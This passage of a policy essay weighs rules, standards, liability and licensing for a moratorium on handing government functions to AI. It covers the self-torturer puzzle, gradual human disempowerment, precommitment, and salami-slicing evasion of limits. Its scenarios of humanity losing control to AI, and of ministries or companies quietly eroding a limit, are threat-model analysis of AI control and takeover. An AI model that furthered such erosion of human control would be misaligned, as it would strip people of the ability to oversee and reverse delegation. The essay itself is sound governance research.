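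Frederick Schauer, a philosopher of law, explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why such misfits come with any rule. A restaurant owner puts up a sign forbidding dogs because dogs often annoy diners, but the sign also excludes a quiet guide dog and does nothing about noisy children. If the owner admitted any dog that seemed calm, he would only have a rule of thumb. For Schauer, the generalisation about dogs becomes a rule when it is entrenched, meaning that the owner treats it as a reason to refuse even a dog that would annoy nobody. Entrenchment comes in degrees, so an emergency might still justify an exception.

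On Schauer's account, a commission can therefore be right to refuse the 41st transfer even if it would be harmless. If the commission approved every harmless transfer beyond the limit, it would be deciding each case on its merits, and the limit of 40 would not constrain it. Schauer accepts that a perfect decision-maker would do better without rules. His case for rules depends on how often real decision-makers make mistakes, and he regards rules as a cautious strategy that gives up some of the best outcomes to avoid some of the worst.

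H. L. A. Hart identified a further difficulty in applying rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he uses the example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover an electric toy car. Hart attributes this uncertainty to lawmakers' inability to foresee all the facts and to their partly unsettled aims. Until the toy car arrives, the council has not considered whether children's pleasure is worth some loss of quiet. Because of this "open texture", a rule that is clear about cars can still require an official to make a new choice about toy cars.

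A ban on AI voters would clearly cover a software system with its own ballot. It would be less clear whether the ban covered a woman whose AI assistant fills in her ballot while she glances at the result, or a man who does most of his thinking on a machine. Hart's point about unsettled aims applies especially well to a moratorium, because its purpose is to give people time to work out what they value, and so its drafters would be writing rules to protect something they have not yet fully identified.

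Duncan Kennedy was more troubled by how rules make officials behave. *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) discusses the age at which people can make binding contracts. If the purpose is to protect the immature, a fixed age will deny some mature people the right to contract and leave some immature people unprotected, and officials must accept both results. Rules also let a "bad man" do all the harm that their wording permits. Kennedy connected a preference for rules with individualism, in which people pursue their own interests up to a clear limit, and a preference for standards with altruism. Rival states that distrust each other would probably agree more easily on rules, but they are also the most likely to do whatever harm the wording permits.

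Cass Sunstein adds in *Problems with Rules* (1995) that rules can become outdated as circumstances change, and that people may secretly use discretion when they find a rule absurd. Police officers and juries, for example, may decline to apply it without anyone having to defend the decision. Under a strict limit on transfers of authority to AI, a ministry might call its AI system "advisory" but still let it decide everything.

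AI changes quickly, so Sunstein's first point is serious. Korobkin thinks standards work better when the right answer to the same facts changes from year to year, because a court can adapt without waiting for new legislation. Kaplow argues that lawmakers can revise rules too, as they do with tax codes, and that people still benefit from clear guidance in the meantime. But a treaty is harder to revise than a tax code, since every signatory may have to agree.

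Timothy Endicott makes a positive case for vague law in *The Value of Vagueness* (2011), arguing that precision can bring more arbitrariness than it removes. He gives the example of the English offence of neglecting a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. Parliament could have listed the permitted hours alone or the required meals for each age, but any such list would condemn some good parents and miss many bad ones. The vague offence makes parents consider what their child needs. Similarly, a limit of 40 would only require a ministry to count, while a duty to "keep effective human control" might make it consider whether it could still run its own affairs.

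How much these faults matter depends on which mistakes do the most harm. A litter law that forbids picnickers to leave anything behind is over-inclusive, since an apple core does little harm, but Korobkin notes that taking the core home is little trouble. If a moratorium forbids too much, people lose the benefits of some transfers, perhaps for decades, and the loss would be larger if AI turned out to govern much better than humans. But later generations could still make those transfers, so the moratorium's rules should lean toward over-inclusion, for the same reason that a numerical limit should be cautious. States could still evade such rules, and a strict rule can still direct attention to the wrong thing, as in the case of Endicott's parents.

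### How people respond to each form

Kaplow's analysis treats people as fairly good calculators. Korobkin adds what psychologists have found about judgement, and some of it counts heavily against standards.

People tend to read ambiguous facts in their own favour. In one set of experiments that Korobkin cites, participants who were given the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they were playing. A driver under a "reasonable speed" law will likewise tend to think his own speed reasonable. A government under a ban on unreasonable transfers would probably think its own transfers reasonable and its rival's reckless.

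However, when people are unsure where a legal boundary lies, cautious ones stay well clear of it. This is a drawback in most laws, but it would be welcome in a moratorium, because states that feared an adverse ruling might stop at 25 transfers instead of going to 40. Korobkin does not claim to know whether caution or self-serving judgement generally has the larger effect. Among competing states, self-serving judgement seems likely to matter more, because a state that was cautious alone would fall behind the others.

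Judges have biases too. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. After an accident, a precaution that nobody thought necessary can seem obvious, and Korobkin concludes that courts applying standards will tend to condemn conduct that was reasonable at the time. A commission that reviewed transfers one by one might make the reverse mistake and decide, after 36 transfers without disaster, that they had never been risky.

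Clear rules can also affect how much people value their rights. In experiments, participants who were given a mug wanted more money to give it up than others would pay for one. Korobkin suggests that a clear legal right can have a similar effect, making people less willing to trade it. Lawyers who want efficient bargaining regard this as a drawback. For a moratorium it would be an advantage, because a population that knew it had an exclusive right to vote might be less willing to give it up for better public services.

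People also learn from rules what their community expects. A noise limit of 100 decibels gives considerate neighbours a definite standard, but they may also conclude from it that 99 decibels is fine. Likewise, a limit of 40 transfers could make the 40th look approved, even in a country that would have been wiser to stop at ten.

Large players can also influence a standard on purpose. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that does not know firms' compliance costs. A regulator that waits can learn about those costs from firms' early actions and set a better requirement. But a firm that is large relative to its market will choose its early actions to influence the requirement, which it cannot do when a rule is already in force. A moratorium would have few large players, perhaps two or three governments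 and a handful of companies, and each could make its early transfers look indispensable. Standards also do better in the model when people can cheaply adjust after misjudging what the law requires, but nobody can adjust an irreversible transfer.

Korobkin concludes that no rule can determine whether lawmakers should choose a rule or a standard. They have to weigh the considerations case by case, so the choice itself follows a standard. In a moratorium, one of those considerations largely eliminates the usual form of standard as an option.

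### Why a court could not judge succession afterwards

A court that applies a standard after the event needs enough power to enforce its ruling and a useful remedy to order. It usually has both. If a factory poisons a river, the court will still be there next year, and it can make the owner clean up the river or pay the people downstream.

Suppose instead that a country's 57th transfer ends human control, and someone sues. The courts may be one of the 57 areas transferred to AI. Even if the judges are human and independent, the police and banks that would carry out their order may depend on AI systems. An order to give power back would work only if those systems obeyed it. An award of money would be of little use to people who could no longer protect it.

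Deterrence also fails. A law that courts apply afterwards works mainly because people fear the judgement before they act. But the threat of punishment would be weakest for the most dangerous transfers, because anyone who succeeded in ending human control would have nothing to fear from a human court.

If years passed between a transfer and the loss of control, a court could still order the ministry to reverse the transfer. It could also punish a ministry for creating a risk, as courts punish drunk drivers who have hit nobody. Judgement after a transfer therefore comes in time only if the transfer can still be undone.

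Economists reached a similar conclusion about ordinary disasters. Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability, under which people pay for harm after causing it, with regulation, under which the state controls their conduct beforehand. He identifies four considerations that decide between them:

- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risks
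- whether the parties could pay for all the harm they might do
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to administer

The first of these gives the best case for liability, because AI companies know more about their own systems than a regulator does, and liability would leave the decision to the companies. But a company that runs one ministry's AI may know little about the other 99 areas, and the danger depends on all 100 together.

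A company's inability to pay for the harm it might cause is a strong argument against relying on liability. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a transfer with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But the company cannot lose more than the $1 trillion it owns, so its expected liability is only $10 billion. If it expected a profit of $20 billion, it would go ahead. Losing control of the future may also be a harm that money could not measure or repay.

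The company might also escape a lawsuit altogether. The court may have lost its power, and even if it hasn't, a claimant would have to show which transfer caused the harm. After 57 small transfers, each company could blame the other 56. Richard Posner (2010), in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*, describes a similar problem with radiation, which raises the number of cancers in a population, though no one can tell which patients it made ill. His solution is to combine everyone's claims into a single lawsuit. That works against one polluter, but not when the whole country both caused the harm and suffered it.

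The last consideration is administrative cost, which favours liability because a court acts only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. The saving might be decisive for parking appeals, but it is too small to matter for AI succession.

An earlier version, Shavell (1983), also called *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, concludes that the state should directly constrain serious hazards to health and the environment. Posner argues that for catastrophes, even if the threat of lawsuits prevented 99 per cent of building collapses, the harm from the remaining 1 per cent could exceed the cost of enforcing a building code. He says lawsuits also deter the largest harms least, because those responsible can't pay for them. He doubts that liability would restrain officials either. He thinks mistakes by the heads of the American central bank contributed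 to the financial collapse of 2008, and that the possibility of a lawsuit would probably not have prevented them. A minister who hands over the army to an AI may be just as hard to deter.

Liability could still deal with lesser harms. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argues that regulators know too little and lawsuits deter too little, so combining regulation and liability is generally best. A company whose AI ruined a city's bus timetables could pay damages, but it would be a mistake to rely on lawsuits to protect human government.

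### The licence as a third form

A moratorium doesn't have to rely on rules even if nobody can judge an irreversible transfer afterwards, because someone could judge each transfer beforehand. A ministry would have to obtain a licence before it acted, and a commission would decide each application on its particular facts.

Licensing is easy to overlook because "timing" can mean when the law gets its detailed content, as in Kaplow, or when the state intervenes, as in Posner and Shavell. A speed limit is set in advance, but the police usually enforce it after someone has driven too fast. A medicines regulator judges each new product separately, much as a court does under a standard, but it does so before the company may sell the product. Kaplow recognised that his distinction "may be moot" for licences, since a definite decision comes before the conduct that matters. He still sees a choice between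 announcing a rule for a whole class of applications and deciding the same question repeatedly.

A licence avoids some of the other problems with standards. Applicants do not have to predict the law, because they receive an answer before they act. Kaplow adds that precise decisions are more valuable here than in an ordinary trial, since they directly determine what happens next. Self-serving judgement does less damage, because a government's favourable view of its own transfer does not decide whether the transfer is allowed. That view can still lead the government to apply too often and to complain when the commission refuses.

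The drawback of licensing is that someone has to decide every case, including those that would never have reached a court. In the parking appeals example, suppose each application costs €10,000 to prepare and €80,000 to decide, while error still costs €2,000 per case and drafting €200,000, as under the standard. Licensing 180 councils would then cost €16.76 million, compared with €3.8 million under either the rule or the standard. For a single case, the licence would cost €292,000, only €72,000 more than the standard. Kaplow's reason for using a standard was that cases are rare, which also makes a licence affordable.

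Posner explains in much the same way why the law treats medicines and surgery differently. Regulators can test every new drug, and an unsafe one might harm millions of people. They can't approve every operation in advance, and a surgeon's mistake usually injures one patient. Transferring military command to an AI system resembles releasing a new drug, while using one to schedule truck repairs resembles a single operation. The second comparison no longer holds if enough small systems together amount to command of the army.

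A licensing system also depends on a rule, because ministries have to know when they need a licence. If they had to apply only for "significant" transfers, each ministry would decide for itself what was significant, and the commission would never see the transfers that ministries had wrongly judged insignificant. So the drafters would still need a fixed definition of a transfer, such as one based on how often officials change the AI's decisions.

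The main objection to a licence is that it restores the discretion that rules were supposed to remove. People adopt a bright line partly because they don't trust whoever would otherwise decide, and a licence hands the decision back to a commission. Posner warns that licensing can greatly increase the cost of compliance, and that a valuable permit is worth a bribe. Few permits would be worth more than permission to run a country's courts or armed forces. He also notes that simple rules suit societies whose judges are incompetent or corrupt, because outsiders can easily check whether a judge has applied them. A commission that weighed 20 factors would be harder to check, since it could nearly always find a respectable reason to grant the licence.

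A commission that decides case by case also has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it considers 60 dangerous transfers and has a 1 per cent chance each time of wrongly approving one that humans cannot reverse. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. A fixed line with a 20 per cent chance of being too permissive would be safer, provided states kept to it. Real mistakes would not be independent, since a careful commission might get nearly everything right and a captured one nearly everything wrong. But a ministry that is refused can apply again the next year, which gives the commission another chance to approve the transfer wrongly.

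Defenders of licensing can answer that rules only move discretion elsewhere. The drafters used theirs when they chose the number 40. Officials will use more when they decide whether the electric toy car counts as a vehicle, and if Sunstein is right, they will use some of it covertly. If the treaty requires a commission to publish its reasons, the commission has to make its decisions openly.

This answer is correct, but the two kinds of discretion are not equally dangerous. Drafters choose the limit before they know which ministry will want the 41st transfer, and before that ministry has spent ten years and a large budget preparing for it. A commission decides with much better information but under much more pressure. The better information is useful only if it could change the decision. It might for tax collection, where a good record and a trained reserve of human staff could make a transfer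 safe to reverse. It is hard to imagine what an applicant could show to justify giving AI control of the commission itself, so a flat ban on that transfer would give up almost nothing.

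## When each step is worth taking and the whole is not

If every transfer did more good than harm when judged by itself, a commission could bring about succession without making a mistake. Suppose each of the 100 transfers in the handover series saves €1 billion a year and takes away too little human control for anyone to notice. Voters prefer one transfer to none, two to one, and so on up to 100. After the hundredth, they would gladly give up the whole €100 billion a year to govern themselves again. This can happen without anyone deceiving them or any AI system plotting to take power.

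### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) described a man with the same problem. The man agrees to carry a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may stay where he is or advance by one setting, and each advance earns him $10,000. He can never go back. If he advances every week, after about 19 years he will have $10 million and be in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

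The version of *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994) in Quinn's book *Morality and Action* lets him try different settings at the start of each week before the dial returns to its previous position, so he can't plead ignorance either. A country can't try life after 80 transfers and then go back, so it would have to choose its stopping point knowing much less than he does.

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences are not transitive. Under the standard theory of rational choice, they are irrational because no set of numerical values could represent them. Each setting would need a higher value than the one before it, yet the first would need a higher value than the last. The case is puzzling because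 his preferences are so ordinary. Most people would accept $10,000 for a change they couldn't feel, and most would refuse any sum for a life of agony.

### Choosing a number and keeping to it

Quinn thought the self-torturer should pick a reasonable stopping point and stick to it. In the handover series, a country would settle on a number such as 40 before it began and refuse the 41st transfer. But at 40 it would prefer to have 41, and it could still make one more transfer and stop there. On the usual view, it is irrational to give up something you would prefer and could have. Portmore replies in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that another step might always satisfy the self-torturer's preferences best without always being what he ought to do.

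The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that the self-torturer should keep to his plan. Suppose he planned to stop at setting 25. If he goes on to 26, his reason for going on will be just as persuasive there, so he can expect to continue all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman object in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012) that a rational person knows the last setting is unacceptable, so she has good reason to believe she will stop before it. If she stops at 26, with more money than at 25 and no noticeable increase in pain, it is hard to say what she did wrong.

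They may be right about a single rational person, who controls all her later choices. But the cabinet that approves the 41st transfer may intend to stop there, and a different cabinet will decide about the 42nd. Bratman's prediction is therefore more plausible for a country than for the person he had in mind.

Duncan MacIntosh suggests picking the number at random from a safe range with vague edges. Tenenbaum and Raffman object, as they do to Bratman's plan, that stopping one step later would also be fine. In a treaty, though, a lottery would prevent states from lobbying for the number that suited them, although they could still argue about the range.

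A treaty would also need rules for when its parties may amend it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, discusses when it is rational to revise an earlier intention, and whoever drafts an amendment clause faces much the same question. The clause could let states raise the limit if they learned something new about AI, but not merely because the 41st transfer looked worthwhile, since they would all have known when they signed that it would.

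### Projects that no single step can ruin

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from ordinary projects, such as writing a book. The writer could always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if she did so every time, she would never finish. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if none of the individual choices is. The project requires her to write often enough, and it permits her to write at a particular moment even when she would rather read the newspaper.

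The self-torturer (a woman in their version, who earns $100,000 a step) has two such projects. She wants to make a good sum of money and to live a life fairly free of pain. The second project permits her to stop, and the first requires her not to stop too early. She is rational if she stops at any point where she can still complete both acceptably. Similarly, a country would have to stop in time to keep governing itself, but it could stop at 35, 40 or 41 without making a mistake.

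This describes the predicament well but gives a treaty little to enforce. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that people usually know when to stop without using any method. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web stops while there is still time to finish it. But she has a fair idea of how long the memo will take and can look at the clock. The signatories of a moratorium would not know how much time they had left, and each would want the others to stop first.

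Another of their examples, an amnesiac self-torturer, is more useful to a drafter. He faces the same offers but forgets each one, believes that an accident caused his pain, and expects no more offers. He seems rational at every step, even if he ends in agony. A commission whose members changed every two years and saw one application at a time would be in much the same position. Comparing each result with the country as it was before the first transfer would make up for the forgetting, but the commission would also have to consider the transfers likely to follow.

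The same reasoning can favour a transfer. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that someone who receives the offer only once should take the money. A country might then reasonably accept an isolated transfer that it ought to refuse if it were one of a hundred.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Luke Elson objects that if vague projects are just sorites arguments, they give no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's problem is an instance of the sorites argument, and Elson thinks their denial fails. Even if he is right, the country still has to stop somewhere, and the dispute doesn't affect which numbers would be acceptable.

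### Whether an unnoticeable step does harm

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argue in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong. As Tenenbaum and Raffman report it, the self-torturer should try the settings many times in different orders and describe each one. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" the other 3.7 per cent, while at the next setting the figures are 96 and 4. She can't feel the difference in any single comparison, but the record is evidence that the second setting hurts a little more. Some neighbouring settings must differ in this way, because the first and last feel completely different.

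If small harms are real, they can outweigh the savings before anyone notices. Suppose the first transfer does harm worth €60 million a year, the second €120 million, the third €180 million, and so on, while each still saves €1 billion. The 16th transfer does €960 million of harm and is just worth making, but the 17th does €1.02 billion and is not. After 33 transfers the country is worse off than at the start, and all 100 do €303 billion of harm for €100 billion of savings. On this account the voters did make mistakes, and the first, the 17th transfer, made the country only €20 million worse off.

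No study could show that the limit belongs exactly before the 17th transfer, but the country would not need that precision. On these figures, stopping after 16 transfers gives a net benefit of €7.84 billion a year, and stopping after 20 gives €7.4 billion. A somewhat arbitrary limit therefore loses little if it is roughly right. This no longer holds if the harm comes all at once, when some transfer turns out to be impossible to reverse.

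A country could still keep a record like the self-torturer's. Officials might regularly run an area for a day without AI, and the government could count how often they managed it. The loss would be much easier to measure over many steps than over one. By the usual statistical standards, the government would need more than 60,000 drills at each stage to detect a fall in the success rate from 96.3 to 96 per cent over one step, but only about 420 at each stage to detect a fall from 99 per cent before the first transfer to 96 per cent now.

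Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about what she feels now, and not about how often she would use a word. They also think the solution fails when each step carries a small separate risk, as smoking might. If smoking causes cancer through damage that builds up in the lungs, there may be a point at which the next cigarette is no longer worth it. But if each cigarette has the same small chance of starting a cancer, the last choice is exactly like the first, and under standard theory the smoker should either always smoke or never smoke. They find this implausible, since a person who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems perfectly rational.

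Suppose, similarly, that each transfer has an independent 1 per cent chance of ending human control. If the first is worth the risk, so is the hundredth, yet the chance of losing control at some point in those hundred transfers is about 63 per cent. On the standard theory, a government that could not accept that risk would have to refuse the first transfer. A rule of "never" may be too strict for cigarettes, but it is less absurd when the possible loss is permanent and affects everyone. That would be a reason to ban the riskiest kinds of transfer outright instead of rationing them.

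### Why ending rivalry would not be enough

Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005) that this sort of outcome can arise without conflict between people. Since each bit of pollution has a negligible effect, a completely united group could follow its understandable preferences to a ruined environment, just as the self-torturer follows his to agony. People often blame such outcomes on competition, in which each country does what suits it and leaves the others to bear the harm. If Andreou is right, a world government with no rivals could still make all 100 transfers, and a treaty that ended the race between states would still need a stopping point.

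Elson applies the idea to governments in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026). A small rise in British aviation taxes might close a regional airport and cost people their jobs while barely affecting the climate. Judged on its own, the tax looks pointless, and so does nearly every other climate policy. Elson therefore thinks governments should judge the policies together and keep to a target. He accepts that a target such as 2°C of warming is partly arbitrary, and compares it to aiming for eight hours of sleep instead of seven hours and 55 minutes. He thinks people should still keep to it, because agreeing on a goal is much easier than refusing exceptions later.

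A limit of 40 transfers would work the same way. The minister who refused the 41st would have to tell the public, truthfully, that a cheaper and better service was available and that adopting it would barely affect human control.

### When each step weakens the power to stop

The self-torturer can always refuse the next $10,000, however high the dial. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a process in which each step makes the next one harder to refuse. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence through small improvements in AI, without a sudden jump in ability or AI systems seeking power.

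Their argument begins with why economies, cultures and states serve people. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people's labour and thought, which the authors think may matter more than the steering. This need is easy to overlook because no one has ever lived in a society without it.

The economy is the simplest example. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of output goes to labour. Cafés sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have it because somebody needs their work. If AI systems could do that work more cheaply, people would lose their wages and firms would have less reason to supply what people want. Competition would push firms to replace workers anyway, as in *The Silent Consensus*. People would also stop learning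 skills that they expected machines to take over, so the replacement would come sooner.

Culture has depended on people because ideas and customs needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems came to write, select and pass on most of what spreads, a harmful idea could outlive the people it ruined. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users and newspapers wrote about Sydney, what they wrote became training data for later models, and models from other companies can now imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

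States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Suppose a state raises €100 billion a year, €80 billion of it from taxes on people's work. A year-long general strike would cost it most of its income. If AI companies later pay €90 billion of the €100 billion, the same strike would cost only €10 billion, and AI systems could keep government offices open meanwhile. The paper compares this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and find it easier to ignore them. An army of machines would remove another check, because human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

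Kulveit and colleagues think these systems can make each other worse just as easily as they can correct each other. The state could protect workers, and public opinion could restrain the state. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and the friendlier laws that result bring them more profit. Even a well-meant remedy may only move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

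This makes the handover series a worse guide than it first seemed. A country might stop after handing over 40 public areas and keep human officials in the other 60, while its voters came to rely on AI systems for their income, their news and much of their companionship. The officials would still answer to the voters, but the voters would have little bargaining power left. The harm done by the next transfer therefore depends on changes outside the series, which a limit on handing over public decisions would not restrain.

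In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the paper and thinks it understates its case. He stresses that people could be disempowered simply because those who hand over more decisions to AI systems do better than those who hand over fewer, even if the systems never disobey, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or work together against people. He also argues that stopping people from using AI systems would be far harder than stopping companies from building them. This is a serious objection to any succession moratorium that leaves development alone, because it would have to restrain everyone who could gain by delegating a little more.

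Kulveit and colleagues are not much more hopeful about limits. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems may own, but expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more burdensome a limit is, the more people will try to get around it. And if only some countries accept one, the countries where people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies. They leave it to future research to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened, so their work supports having a limit but doesn't specify where it should be.

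Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described, because they include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He cites the historian Alex Roland's remark that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects the future to branch, reverse or break suddenly, perhaps because of conflict over AI that has not yet arrived.

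He is right that a smooth slide with no serious opposition would be unusual. But *Gradual Disempowerment* is partly about why opposition would lose its force, and strikes and boycotts work only while somebody needs the workers and customers. Early resistance might therefore lead to a moratorium, but people who resisted late would have much less to withhold.

### Whether a smaller share of power would be bad

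Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, but control a shrinking share of what happens. In the absolute case they struggle to obtain food, land and energy, or lose their basic freedoms.

In an online discussion of the paper's summary, one reader argued that relative disempowerment could be good. The aristocracy lost power during the industrial revolution, yet individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people lived better. Humans could likewise own land and shares, trade with AI systems, and live like retired people. The law would protect them, just as it now protects each person from the far greater combined strength of everyone else. And if AI systems have interests that matter morally, their gains should count too.

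Other readers asked what humans could sell once machines did nearly everything better. They doubted people could invest as well as AI systems, in which case AI systems might eventually own everything. One asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests.

The authors' position is less absolute than the paper's title suggests. They compare the future of human culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who in some ways produce more elaborate art than ever but have little say in the states around them. They say a comparable future for human culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself". But they think losing the ability to direct the economy would waste an enormous part of humanity's potential, even if nobody's standard of living fell. They also worry that relative disempowerment would leave people unable to prevent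 absolute disempowerment.

They also mention the aristocracy, but draw a different lesson. Citing Beren Millidge, they note that English landowners began with most of the wealth and still lost their power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital may not protect humans for long. The two lessons are compatible, since aristocrats lost power and mostly lived on in comfort. But an impoverished earl could take a job, and the people who replaced him needed the same food and courts as he did, so they had reason to keep laws that also protected him. It is much less clear that AI systems would have a similar reason to keep laws that protect humans.

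Someone who found relative disempowerment acceptable could still support a moratorium. Mowshowitz grants that succession need not mean disaster, but thinks the prospects are especially poor if people lose control unintentionally. But the objection affects how strict the limit should be. If a comfortable minority share of power were safe, there would be less reason to stop at 30 transfers instead of 60.

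### Binding later decisions

A country that foresees that it will want the 41st transfer may try to bind itself beforehand. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why even a wise and well-meaning government might need to. They showed that the best plan today may stop being the best choice later, even though the government's aims have not changed and it has made no mistake. This is called time inconsistency.

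One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. Suppose, to add some figures, that building there is worth €20 million to the residents, flood defences would cost the state €50 million, and an undefended flood would do €100 million of damage. It would be best if nobody built. But once the houses are there, the state will spend €50 million rather than let people lose €100 million. The residents can predict this, so they build. If the state could bind itself never to build defences, it would not face this problem.

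A ministry could exploit a commission in the same way. If it expects the commission to give in over the 41st area, it has no reason to keep training human staff there. By the time it applies, the service would collapse without approval, so approving really would be the better choice. A commission that always did what was best at the time would encourage this behaviour, but a fixed limit would discourage it if the ministry believed the limit would hold.

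Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone could see when a government broke them, and procedures that made the rules slow to change. For example, they suggested that new economic rules take effect only after two years. A moratorium could likewise delay any increase in the limit, so that the increase would come too late to help the ministry that asked for it.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), studied a different reason for abandoning plans. People and animals tend to give far too much weight to imminent rewards. In his formula, a reward of size *A* after a delay of *D* has a present value of *A* / (1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. Let *k* be 1 and measure delays in years. Suppose that approving a transfer gives ministers a benefit of 55 at once, while refusing it gives them 100 a year later. Four years before the decision, approval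 is worth 55/5 = 11 and refusal 100/6, or about 16.7, so they resolve to refuse. On the day of the decision, approval is worth 55 and refusal only 100/2 = 50, so they approve.

Ainslie thinks people overcome this with personal rules. Someone who wants to stop drinking sees tonight's choice as a test of what she will do on all similar nights, so she is choosing between drinking on all of them and drinking on none. Suppose ministers face the same choice today, in four years and in eight, and believe they will decide all three alike. Approval is then worth 55 + 11 + 6.1 = 72.1, and refusal 50 + 16.7 + 10 = 76.7. They refuse, although they are as impatient as before.

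The rule works only while they believe that approving today means approving later too. If they have resolved to stop at exactly 40 transfers, the 41st plainly breaks the resolution and gives them reason to expect they will break it again. If they have resolved to stop at "about 40", they can approve the 41st and still believe they are keeping to it. They then no longer treat today's choice as a test, so they go back to comparing 55 with 50 and approve. The same will be true of the 42nd. This is why resolutions without a sharp stopping point tend to fail, even when they are sincere. Some vague resolutions do succeed, such as a writer's resolution to finish a book, but a writer who falls behind can usually catch up.

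Ainslie's account comes from research on individuals, whereas a government is made up of many people with different impulses. Elections may still have a similar effect, because savings that arrive before an election matter more to a government than losses that arrive after it.

Ainslie also observed that many heavy drinkers find it easier to give up alcohol than to drink in moderation. One drink clearly breaks a rule of abstinence, but a drinker can always argue that one more is still moderate. People who overeat can't abstain, because they have to eat something. A ban on AI voters resembles abstinence, while a limit on AI in public administration is more like a diet, since few governments will do without AI altogether and a limit of 40 transfers is as artificial as a limit on calories. According to Ainslie, strict rules also carry a risk, because someone who breaks one may lose faith in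 her ability to keep it and stop trying. The drafters of a moratorium would therefore need to decide in advance how a country that had made a 41st transfer could return to 40.

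## How adversaries, precedents and habit weaken a line

A country may sincerely resolve to stop at 40 transfers, but the limit can still fail because of what others do. A rival government can test how large a breach it can get away with. Courts and parliaments can treat one exception as a reason for the next, and inspectors can gradually change what they count as a breach.

### Salami slicing

Salami slicing means deliberately passing a limit in steps too small to provoke a response. Unlike drift, it requires someone who wants the final result. Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have defeated his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

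In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling thought a child must have invented salami tactics, which wear down a limit in small steps. The child's parents tell him not to go in the water, so he sits on the bank and puts his feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before, and starts to wade. He goes a little deeper and argues that it averages out because he also comes back. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

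The tactic works because a trivial breach seldom justifies the burden of enforcing a limit. Schelling notes that no government is likely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. Every commitment therefore has a threshold below which it does not operate, and even the committed government may be unsure where that threshold is. An adversary can probe for it, for example by stopping a convoy. If the other side protests, he says it was an accident. If nobody protests, he stops the next one too, and soon claims a right to do so.

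A ministry could test a moratorium in much the same way. Suppose it lets an AI system approve benefit claims for one weekend with no official on duty. If the other signatories complain, the ministry blames a software fault. If they say nothing, it repeats this every weekend, and a year later it can call the arrangement established practice.

Slow pressure can also get around a commitment without breaching it. Schelling observes that landlords rarely evict tenants by force, because turning off the water and electricity works as well and provokes less of a reaction. A company that wanted a ministry to depend on its AI could likewise stop maintaining the software that human officials use. Nobody would have transferred anything, but each month the officials would find it harder to manage without the AI.

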